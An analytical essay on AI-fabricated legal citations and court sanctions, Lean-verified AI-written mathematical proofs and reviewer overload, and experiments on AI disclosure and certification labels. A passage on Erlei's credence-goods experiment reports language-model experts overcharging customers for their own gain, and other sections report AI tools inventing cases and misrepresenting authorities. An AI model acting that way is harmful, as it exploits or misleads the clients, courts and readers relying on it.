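On 1 March 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. They had used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. The brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist and included quotations from them, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents.

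Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers filed their own brief questioning the cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the plaintiff's two lawyers to produce the decisions, and they submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. They began to admit what had happened only on 25 May.

In his June ruling, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and ordered the lawyers to write to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. He did not object to AI itself. LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023) quotes him as writing that existing rules "impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys". In the *Mata v Avianca* sanctions order, he added that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after their opponents raised the problem.

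### How many cases there are

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 2,184 cases listed in mid-October. Of these, 1,492 were in the United States, where 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October.

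Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content, meaning false material that an AI made up. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though in some of the included decisions AI use remained unconfirmed. Many entries record only a warning, so not all 2,334 cases led to punishment.

The database misses fakes that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not write about. It also covers the United States better than other countries, because American court records are easier to get. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected or confirmed cases in Britain by late October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026 alone, according to Bot Mutiny's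 *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

The database also does not give an error rate, which would require a sample of all filings, including those that nobody challenged. Sobel, Liu and Park (2026), in *A Typology of Typos*, examined millions of US filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations. About 6% were defective in every year, including the years before ChatGPT. Human errors can look much like invented cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of automated citation checkers, found a brief that cited volume 216 of a law report for a case in volume 276.

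This result suggests that fake citations were still a small part of a much older problem in 2025. Charlotin similarly told Robert that, all things considered, there are not that many cases. But the result doesn't show that hallucinations are rare. If a million citations include 60,000 ordinary mistakes, replacing 1,000 good citations with invented ones raises the defect rate only from 6% to 6.1%.

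### How courts have responded

Most penalties are modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in 158 of 587 US cases involving lawyers. The median was $3,000, and the largest, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, was about $110,000. These figures mix fines with awards of the other side's legal fees. Only 116 entries record a professional sanction.

Some lawyers have faced limits on their right to practise, as well as fines and costs orders. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practising before it for six months. An Australian lawyer lost the right to practise as a principal, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026). In Ontario, a disciplinary case ended with an order for C$31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with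 $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest such figure in Canada.

Courts disagree about whether AI needs separate rules. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring anyone who files a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output, but it decided against the rule, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state rule that instead requires filers to verify that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate, whatever tool they used. The state rule seems better suited to the problem, since a reader can check a citation but can rarely prove how someone wrote it.

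Judges have also begun to admonish lawyers who fail to spot fake citations in an opponent's brief, and in at least two cases they refused such lawyers fees or other relief, according to an *ABA Journal* article quoted by Currier (2026). Lawyers who do find fakes can gain from it. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October 2026 a New York federal judge ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI errors.

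### Tests of tools sold to lawyers

After *Mata*, vendors of legal databases offered lawyers AI tools that they presented as safer. These tools search a library of real legal documents, then use a language model to write an answer from the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said the method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw research tool.

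Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested those claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study led from Stanford University. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, so the researchers first published results for LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and a narrower Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. They added the Westlaw tool after Thomson Reuters gave them access.

The researchers registered their 202 questions publicly in advance, so they could not favour questions that the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand.

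The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. For example, an answer that correctly said the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited a case about police questioning would count. They counted refusals and answers without citations as incomplete.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
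|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model that the researchers tested without a legal database. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low largely because it often failed to give complete answers. About a fifth of Lexis+ AI's complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with nearly half of those from each of the other two.

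The hallucination rates are based on 202 questions and have margins of error of five to seven points, so Westlaw's higher rate is unlikely to be due to chance. The questions were not a random sample of what lawyers ask, and an easier set would have produced fewer errors. The trick questions don't explain the results, however, because the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises.

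LexisNexis's claim could be true if a hallucination meant only a link to a nonexistent document. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it linked to a real case by another judge. An answer from the Westlaw tool had the Nebraska Supreme Court reversing the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which is impossible. A lawyer would notice that error at once. They also list four Westlaw answers that gave the opposite of what a court had held, which a lawyer could easily miss.

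These percentages are out of date because the vendors and their models have since changed. *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that Charlotin tracked changes in the vendors' marketing and found that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly. Errors from specialist products still reach court. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers.

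Later tests have focused on subtler errors than invented cases. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that the legal AI company Harvey tested AI-written briefs and found that even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that conceded points they should have contested, left out good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found misrepresentations of real authorities much harder to detect than citations to the wrong authority, partly because two passages can discuss the same doctrine but support different conclusions.

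### An opponent in place of an auditor

An opposing lawyer can catch invented citations in a brief without the access to the AI tool, the set of test questions or the funding for grading that an auditor would need. She reads the brief because her client may lose if its claims stand, and she checks the citations that matter to the case instead of a sample. Court decisions are public, so she doesn't need the AI company's help to prove that a cited case doesn't exist. The judge can then sanction the brief's author.

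The first step has also become very cheap. Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for, runs a free citation lookup service, which software developers can use to check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Courts could run such a check on every filing. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson consider how much of this work automation could take over from judges.

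This system fails if the opponent doesn't read the filings. Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that in June 2026 a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI to argue it. Sometimes the court itself finds the fakes, as a federal court in Delaware did in a case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. But a judge who has to check everything loses much of the benefit of having two sides.

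Opponents also judge the brief, and rarely the tool used to write it. In Vaquill's analysis, only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name the AI product. Of those 117, roughly half name ChatGPT, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Nobody knows how many briefs people wrote with each tool, so these figures cannot show which tool is safest. Lawyers may learn from court cases to be more careful with AI in general, but the cases do little to help them tell which tools deserve more trust.

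The consulting firm Deloitte had no opposing party to check its work when it wrote a A$440,000 report for the Australian government. In October 2025 it agreed to refund part of the fee after admitting that it had used generative AI to help produce the report, which contained several errors, according to a news story quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI. The government had already accepted and published the report when Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed false references in it. The discovery depended on a reader who happened to know the subject and had no duty to check the report. If the government had kept the report private, the errors might have remained.

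### What the courts miss

A real case that does not support the argument is more likely to go unnoticed than an invented one. It passes any check that the case exists, and a quick skim may confirm that it concerns the right area of law, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out. Finding the error requires reading the decision carefully. Lawyers also overstated what precedents supported long before AI, so a judge may treat an inaccurate description of a case as ordinary advocacy.

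AI-written evidence can be even harder to check, because no public database records things like how a victim feels. Bot Mutiny describes an English case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement it could write.

Most legal work never reaches a judge. A lawyer may use AI to draft a will, review a lease or advise a client not to sue, and no opponent reads the result. For most clients this work is a credence good, meaning they cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. An error in a will may stay hidden until the client has died and can no longer explain what they wanted. Charlotin's database cannot show how often such errors occur.

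People without lawyers get the least protection. They account for 59% of the US entries. Many rely on free or cheap AI tools because they cannot afford a lawyer, as Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford observes in a passage quoted by Willison. Judges in New York have spared them large fines, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). This leniency is humane, but it doesn't restore a claim lost by relying on false law. People without lawyers are also poorly placed to catch errors in the other side's brief, so a careless lawyer is less likely to be caught by them than by another lawyer.

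### Whether lawyers use AI less or check it more

When the *Mata* story broke, Willison hoped it would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. It didn't stop them from using AI. In a 2026 survey cited by Hicks, 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara, California, compared with almost none in 2022. The exact share is uncertain, because one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings.

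Fake citations may nevertheless be getting rarer. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. The last figure exaggerates the fall, because the quarter was not over and he adds some cases late. His database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of them must have come from earlier quarters.

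Charlotin told Robert that better AI models and tools explain most of the decline. Greater care by lawyers could also explain it, and the case counts cannot distinguish between the two causes. But if AI use is rising while cases fall, fear of AI is a poor explanation for the decline.

The penalties give lawyers a stronger reason to confirm that a case exists than to read it. Suppose a brief has 20 citations and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Looking up the cases at a minute each would cost $100, and reading them at 15 minutes each would cost $1,500. If the only danger were a $3,000 fine, looking them up would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a fine by more than about 3 percentage points, while reading them would have to cut it by more than 50. Lawyers can also lose clients, their reputations and their licences, which makes both checks more worthwhile, but reading still costs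 15 times as much.

A Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, shows how superficial a correction can be. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had revised the brief with AI and had not verified the citations. His corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, and the defendants had to write to the court again. His firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

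## AI-written mathematics: machine-checked proofs and overloaded reviewers

Software can confirm that a cited court case exists, but a person still has to read the decision to see whether it supports the argument. In mathematics, a program can verify every step of a proof if the author writes it in a suitable formal language, so readers can rely on the result without trusting the author. AI companies had proofs checked this way for many of the theorems they published in 2026. That year, mathematicians and computer scientists received far more papers than they could read.

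### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that it checks proofs down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. All the results below use the proof assistant Lean.

To produce a machine-checked proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first writes a formal statement: for any whole numbers a and b, if a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n, then a + b = 2k for some whole number k. The author then writes a formal proof, which supplies k = m + n and shows that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms or previously checked theorems. The kernel would reject the proof if the author had supplied k = m + n + 1.

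Everything that helps to write the proof, including any AI, stays outside the kernel, so the proof's length and origin don't matter. One example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a formal version in 11 days. People won't read its 13 million lines and don't need to, because the kernel checks them.

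An author could still cheat by leaving a gap marked "to be proved" or by adding a convenient axiom. Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, so a reader can look for both. The Fermat proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The kernel can also have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, mentions a recent bug of the most serious kind, which affects whether Lean's results are sound. The usual protection is to check the same proof with several kernels written by different people, which are unlikely to share a fault.

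### A counterexample that strangers could check

An operator is a rule for moving the points of a space. When a globe spins, its axis stays in place, and mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on the standard infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (where lengths and angles work much as in ordinary geometry) has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space.

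Mathematicians had announced before that the answer to the invariant subspace problem was yes. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in January 2013, but a gap in their argument came to light within days and they withdrew the paper. In 2023 Per Enflo posted a 13-page proof, which Brownlowe (2023) described in *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?*. Enflo had helped settle the same question for a more general class of spaces in the 1980s, so readers who went by reputation had good reason to believe him. Three years later, other mathematicians still had not endorsed the proof.

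On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, with Claude as its author, that answers the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes the method. Claude built the operator as the limit of simpler ones on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, then showed that assuming such a subspace exists leads to a contradiction. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument. The Lean version of the proof has no gaps and no extra axioms, and two separate checkers accepted its main theorems.

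Outsiders could repeat the check without asking Anthropic for anything. Within four days, the little-known website Go Check Yourself had rebuilt the proof and run it through three kernels, according to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). The site also deleted the word "closed" from the theorem, which makes the theorem false, and the proof failed as it should. The Stanford team that tested legal research tools, by comparison, depended on Thomson Reuters for access to one of them.

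### A faster Fourier transform, on paper

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Since 1965 the standard method has needed about N log N operations for N samples, and nobody knew whether a better one existed. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that, in the usual theoretical model, the minimum is about N√(log N). The proof shows that no method can use fewer operations and that some method comes arbitrarily close to that number.

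Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that both halves have Lean proofs. Within a day, a blogger had rebuilt them on a personal computer, which took about four hours. When the blogger changed the theorem's exponent from 1/2 to 1/3, the checker rejected it. This rebuild used only Lean's own kernel and needed four small patches, so it was less thorough than the three-kernel check of the invariant subspace proof.

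Machine-checked proofs make checking more worthwhile for users. The author, or the author's AI, has to write the formal proof only once. After that, a check takes a few hours of computer time, and one careful stranger can do it for everybody.

### What the checker leaves to people

The kernel verifies that the formal statement is true, but people have to decide whether it is the statement they meant. For example, Google DeepMind's formalization, *Invariant Subspace Problem*, requires the space to have at least two dimensions. Without that condition, a single line would be a counterexample, because a line contains no smaller subspace except its zero point. An AI could then refute the statement in a few steps, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

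Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the paper. It lists the differences, which include a different kind of limit in the construction and an extra factor of two in one estimate. Neither affects the final theorem. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that Claude had proved the version already in Lean's community library, but a new theorem often has no accepted version to compare with. Even so, reading a statement and its definitions is a much smaller job for a specialist than reading the whole proof.

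Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries more about wrongly coded theorems than about bugs in Lean. He cites a paper arguing that one Lean formalization does not match the written proof it accompanies. The theorem may still be true when this happens, but readers of the written proof are studying an unchecked argument.

The kernel also cannot check whether a result matters. OpenAI's theorem covers the number of additions but not the time a computer spends moving data, which takes up most of the running time in practice. With a million samples, the old method needs roughly 20 operations per sample and the new minimum is roughly 4.5, so the best possible program would run only four or five times faster. Maier expects medical scanners and audio software to keep the old method. Theorists care much more about the result because they had been trying to prove a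 lower bound of this kind since the 1970s.

The largest gap is in human understanding of the proofs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers that fully or partly solve 372 open problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the problems, the unique games conjecture. She found the paper on it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", though it came with a Lean proof. Two weeks later, in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) had still not checked most of the details of a paper in his own specialty. He believed that OpenAI's employees mostly didn't understand the papers either.

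Only about 45% of the 722 papers had Lean code. By mid-November, three of the roughly 400 without it had been retracted over a sign error. That is under 1%, but few people had read the rest closely, so more of them could be faulty.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release "industrial pollution". They argue that a proof becomes knowledge when people read, criticise and use it, and that too many papers exhaust the attention this takes. They are right that attention is scarce. But a theorem with a sound formal proof is true whether or not anyone understands it, and Kevin Buzzard, who leads a long-running human effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, told Anthropic that AI-written formal proofs are now solid enough to build on. People can also understand a short proof quickly. The mathematician Cătălin Badea published a readable walkthrough of the five-page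 counterexample within days.

Most of the public will never run Lean. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) argues that believing a Lean-checked claim is still basically an appeal to authority. That is correct for anyone who can't read the formal statement, and in one experiment formal verification barely changed lay users' trust. But a Lean check is a better authority than most, because many strangers can repeat it and any of them could build a reputation by finding a fault.

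### Reviewers under strain

Before journals and conferences publish a paper, other researchers read it and judge whether it is correct and worth publishing. In January 2025, Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* predicted that proof assistants would let these reviewers spend less time on correctness and more on merit. But AI has also multiplied the number of papers whose merit they have to judge. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the computing cost of finding its solutions at roughly $2,000, or about $200 per problem. At $100 an hour, $200 would pay a specialist for two hours of reading.

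STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC listed 1,665. Its committee has 99 members, so if every paper gets three reviews, each member has about 50 reviews to write, minus any they pass to outside reviewers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, and tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

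The committee's worry is that people can now use AI to solve important problems without understanding them. It adopted several rules as experiments:

- Each author may submit at most five papers.
- Authors give their names, and the organisers make every submission public.
- An author must record a video explaining the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may all use AI, but they must disclose it.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20- to 30-minute video with the author visible, and don't allow an AI to present. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

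These rules test the author more than the theorem, and none of them requires a formal proof. The video should deter authors who don't understand their papers more than those who do, because someone who understands the paper can record it in an afternoon, while someone who doesn't must first learn the subject. But an author can rehearse an AI-written script, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, and reviewers don't have to watch any.

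Named authors have a reputation to lose, but tired reviewers may favour people they know. The limit of five restrains prolific authors but does not address growth in the number of authors. The conference will announce its decisions in February 2027, so it is too early to say whether the rules improve the selection. For its sister conference, FOCS, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask researchers in *FOCS community survey* whether selecting the best papers should remain a priority at all.

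Universities have a similar problem when they hire. A long list of theorems used to be decent evidence of ability, because theorems were hard to prove. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, alongside any number of earlier ones. Departments would also test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly, for instance by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard. Fortnow doubts that statements about AI use will help much, since candidates will word them carefully once jobs depend on them. A live talk is harder to fake, but it takes more faculty time, which is already short.

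### Software and everyday questions

The same method can prove that a program does what its specification requires. Suppose an AI writes a program to sort a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that specification, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A proof that the program meets both conditions covers every possible list, whereas testing can check only some of them.

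Few programs have such short specifications. A specification for a hospital's booking system would have to settle what happens when a surgeon falls ill or two patients share a name, and whoever wrote it would forget something. DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against program verification in 1979, and DeMillo and Lipton still count specification among its main weaknesses. AI has weakened their objection that proofs are laborious to write. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, predicts that newcomers to AI proof-writing will get "surprising successes (and interesting failures)" within about two hours. AI can also draft the specification, but someone who knows the hospital still has to decide whether it is right.

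Most questions people ask chatbots have no formal statement of a right answer. Lean could verify the interest calculation in advice about a mortgage, but not whether the borrower should take the loan, which depends on how secure her job is and how much risk she can tolerate. A "verified" mark beside the calculation might well lead her to trust the advice too. Lean also cannot settle questions of fact, because a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises. A chatbot that starts from the premise that Francis is still Pope can reason flawlessly to a wrong answer.

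## Experiments on disclosure and certification labels

Few people will rerun a proof or grade a thousand chatbot answers. Anything they learn about an AI system's quality before relying on it will probably come from a figure or a badge on the screen. Researchers have tested both, but most experiments measured whether the information changed how much people trusted a system, which is easier than measuring whether people trusted the right systems.

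### Choosing among good and bad tools

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users of AI tools behave as the lemons model predicts. In a simulated market, 330 people recruited online each made 30 decisions: ten about whether a photograph of skin showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI tools. Each correct answer earned them about ten pence.

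The researchers simulated the tools so that they could control their quality. Good tools were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten tools were bad, depending on the group. Some people saw only the tools' names, while others also saw each tool's accuracy on a test. That accuracy was about 90% for every good tool and a third of the bad ones, and about 65% for the other bad ones. The pool changed after every decision, so nobody could find one good tool and keep using it.

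Erlei and colleagues compared people's choices with those of a perfect Bayesian, someone who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. Suppose six of the ten tools are bad. Good tools are right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The four good tools show 90%, but so do two of the bad ones, so a tool that shows 90% has a two in three chance of being good and will be right 65% of the time (2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 15%). The researchers expected people to get about 55% right on their own, so a Bayesian would use such a tool. If she could see only the tools' names, she would have to pick from all ten and would be right 45% of the time, so she would do better to decide for herself.

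| Bad tools out of ten | Chance of a right answer from any tool | Chance of a right answer from a tool showing 90% | Delegated decisions that went to a bad tool, names only | Delegated decisions that went to a bad tool, accuracy shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 32.1% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 92.2% | 84.5% |

The accuracy figures helped people avoid bad tools, even though some bad tools looked good. People who saw the figures got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten when three tools were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. With nine bad tools, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

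The figures did not noticeably change how often people used the tools. Across people with and without the figures, the share of decisions delegated to an AI was 60% with three bad tools, 48% with six and 33% with nine. People were right to delegate less as the number of bad tools rose, but a Bayesian of average skill would have gone from always delegating to never delegating. With nine bad tools, even a tool that showed 90% was right only a third of the time. People also overestimated the number of bad tools when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and feedback after every decision did little to correct them. In Lee and See's terms, the figures improved resolution, because people chose better between tools, but overall reliance remained poorly calibrated.

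Erlei and colleagues also conclude that people used the figures much less well as bad tools became more common. They report that the share of delegated decisions going to bad tools was 15 points too high with six bad tools and 55 points too high with nine. These gaps look too large. They match benchmarks of 20% and 30%, which are the bad tools showing 90% as a share of all ten tools. But someone who avoids every tool showing 65% is left with six tools in the first case, two of them bad, and four in the second, three of them bad. Choosing at random among those would still lead to a bad tool 33% and 75% of the time. Against these benchmarks, the share was about one point too high with six bad tools and ten points too high with nine.

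The ten points still matter because they imply that nearly four in ten delegated decisions in that market went to a tool that openly showed the lower figure. The researchers suggest that the more attentive people may have stopped delegating by then, which would leave the less attentive to make most of these choices.

A last group of 30 people faced nine bad tools and one good one, but could also see the quality of the data behind each tool, which revealed the good one with certainty. They got about three more decisions in ten right than people who saw only names. Yet they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions to a tool that was right 90% of the time, and so lost nearly a fifth of what they could have earned. They may have overrated their own judgement, liked being in control or doubted AI in general. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but it shows that people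 can trust a good system too little even when they have complete and truthful information about it.

The experiment's design favored disclosure in several ways. The figures were true, and participants knew how often a bad tool would show a high one. Good and bad tools were also very different, since a tool that is right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions is far worse than a coin toss. Participants found out immediately whether each answer was right, while patients who ask for medical advice often don't. The researchers also fixed prices and the supply of tools, so sellers couldn't train a tool to do well on the test, and good sellers couldn't leave the market.

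### Disclosing what an AI is trying to do

A company could also disclose whose interests its AI serves. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested this in laboratory markets for credence goods, each with four experts and four customers. A customer had either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the expert could tell which. The expert could provide a cheap treatment, which fixed only small problems, or an expensive one, which fixed both. Unless the rules forbade it, the expert could give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

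Markets generally worked better with human experts than with language models. Human experts were more honest than pure self-interest would predict, and customers trusted them more. Language models earned more than human experts, at the customers' expense.

Erlei then let human experts hand their decisions to a language model and choose its goal. Most experts did. The two most popular goals were to maximise the total gain for both sides and to maximise the expert's own gain. When customers could see the goal, experts who chose the total gain won business from those who chose their own, and the market did better than one with human experts alone. The improvement disappeared when customers could not see the goal.

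In this market, trust moved towards the experts who deserved it, but the experimenter guaranteed that the disclosed goal was the model's actual goal. Outside the laboratory, any company can claim that its assistant puts customers first, and customers can't inspect the assistant's instructions. Erlei accepts that private disclosure may need some regulation to be more than "cheap talk".

Letting an AI do the buying may not solve the problem either. Erlei and Meub simulated the same kind of market with the language model GPT-5.1 playing both sides. In theory, buyers gain from verifying which treatment they received because they can then infer the seller's intentions from prices. A seller who earns more on the cheap treatment has a reason to give it to everyone. In the simulations, verification did no better than having no rule. The AI buyers looked at price levels and ignored what the profit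 margins implied. A rule that made sellers liable for solving the buyer's problem brought all the buyers into the market. These results come from one model and may not hold for people or later models.

### Labels that raised trust

A certification label usually gives users less information than a test score. It shows that a product passed, but users must guess how hard it was to pass.

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults, matched to the population by age and gender. Each person picked one scenario in which an AI made a minor decision, such as recommending music, and one in which it made a major decision, such as diagnosing an illness or screening job applicants. They rated their trust in each AI from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss certification label, and asked participants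 to rate each AI again as if it had received the label.

Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for major decisions and from 67 to 73 for minor ones. Willingness to use the AI also rose, from 53 to 61 for major decisions and from 72 to 76 for minor ones. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that labels have more effect when the stakes are high. However, people already trusted the AI more with minor decisions, so they had less room to raise their ratings. The label raised trust by a similar share of the maximum possible increase, 18% for major decisions and 20% for minor ones.

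The study had no comparison group that gave both ratings without seeing a label. Between the two ratings, people also scored the importance of the label's criteria and said whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. By then, many could probably guess what the researchers were looking for. Those who had just called the label important might also have felt inconsistent leaving their trust unchanged. The foundation behind the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, but the researchers designed and analysed the study independently.

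It would be a mistake to read the higher ratings as a sign that the label gave people what they needed.

  

An audit for the label covers 35 criteria in four areas: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Reliability includes criteria such as keeping the service running, but the label does not show how often the AI is right. Some of the 12 interviewees noticed this and warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 understood "fair user interaction" as the label defines it. In the survey, ratings nevertheless rose in every scenario, including medical diagnosis, where accuracy is what a patient most needs to know.

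Comparing separate groups avoids the problems of asking the same people twice. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which some people saw a label for "trustworthy AI" and others did not. In the first two, people imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI called MyJob to screen applicants, then rated it on seven-point scales.

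In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised trust in MyJob's competence by 0.95 points. In the second, with 232 people, the same label raised it by 2.06 points, and a longer version that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.63. The third experiment had 846 participants, chosen to resemble the British population by age, gender and ethnicity, and included a music recommender as well as MyJob. In that experiment, the longer label raised trust in the AI's competence by only 0.79 points, from 4.27 to 5.06. The first two samples came from social media and direct messages, so the third is the best guide to the size of the effect.

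The label also raised agreement with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being". No audit can establish that a program cares about its users. The label seems to have created a good impression that extended to qualities nobody had certified.

Labelling also affected systems without a label. In the third experiment, people who rated one labelled and one unlabelled system gave the unlabelled one 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 from people who saw no labels. However, the researchers told everyone outright when a system had not received a label. A real product would just lack the label, and many users might not notice.

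Whether users should distrust AI tools without a certification label depends on how many suppliers apply for one. In a hypothetical market, 40% of tools are good, and a certifier passes 90% of the good tools submitted to it and 20% of the bad ones. If suppliers submit every tool, only 8% of the unlabelled tools are good, and users are right to avoid them. If suppliers submit only a quarter of the good tools and a quarter of the bad ones, 35% of the unlabelled tools are good, so a missing label is very weak evidence that a tool is bad.

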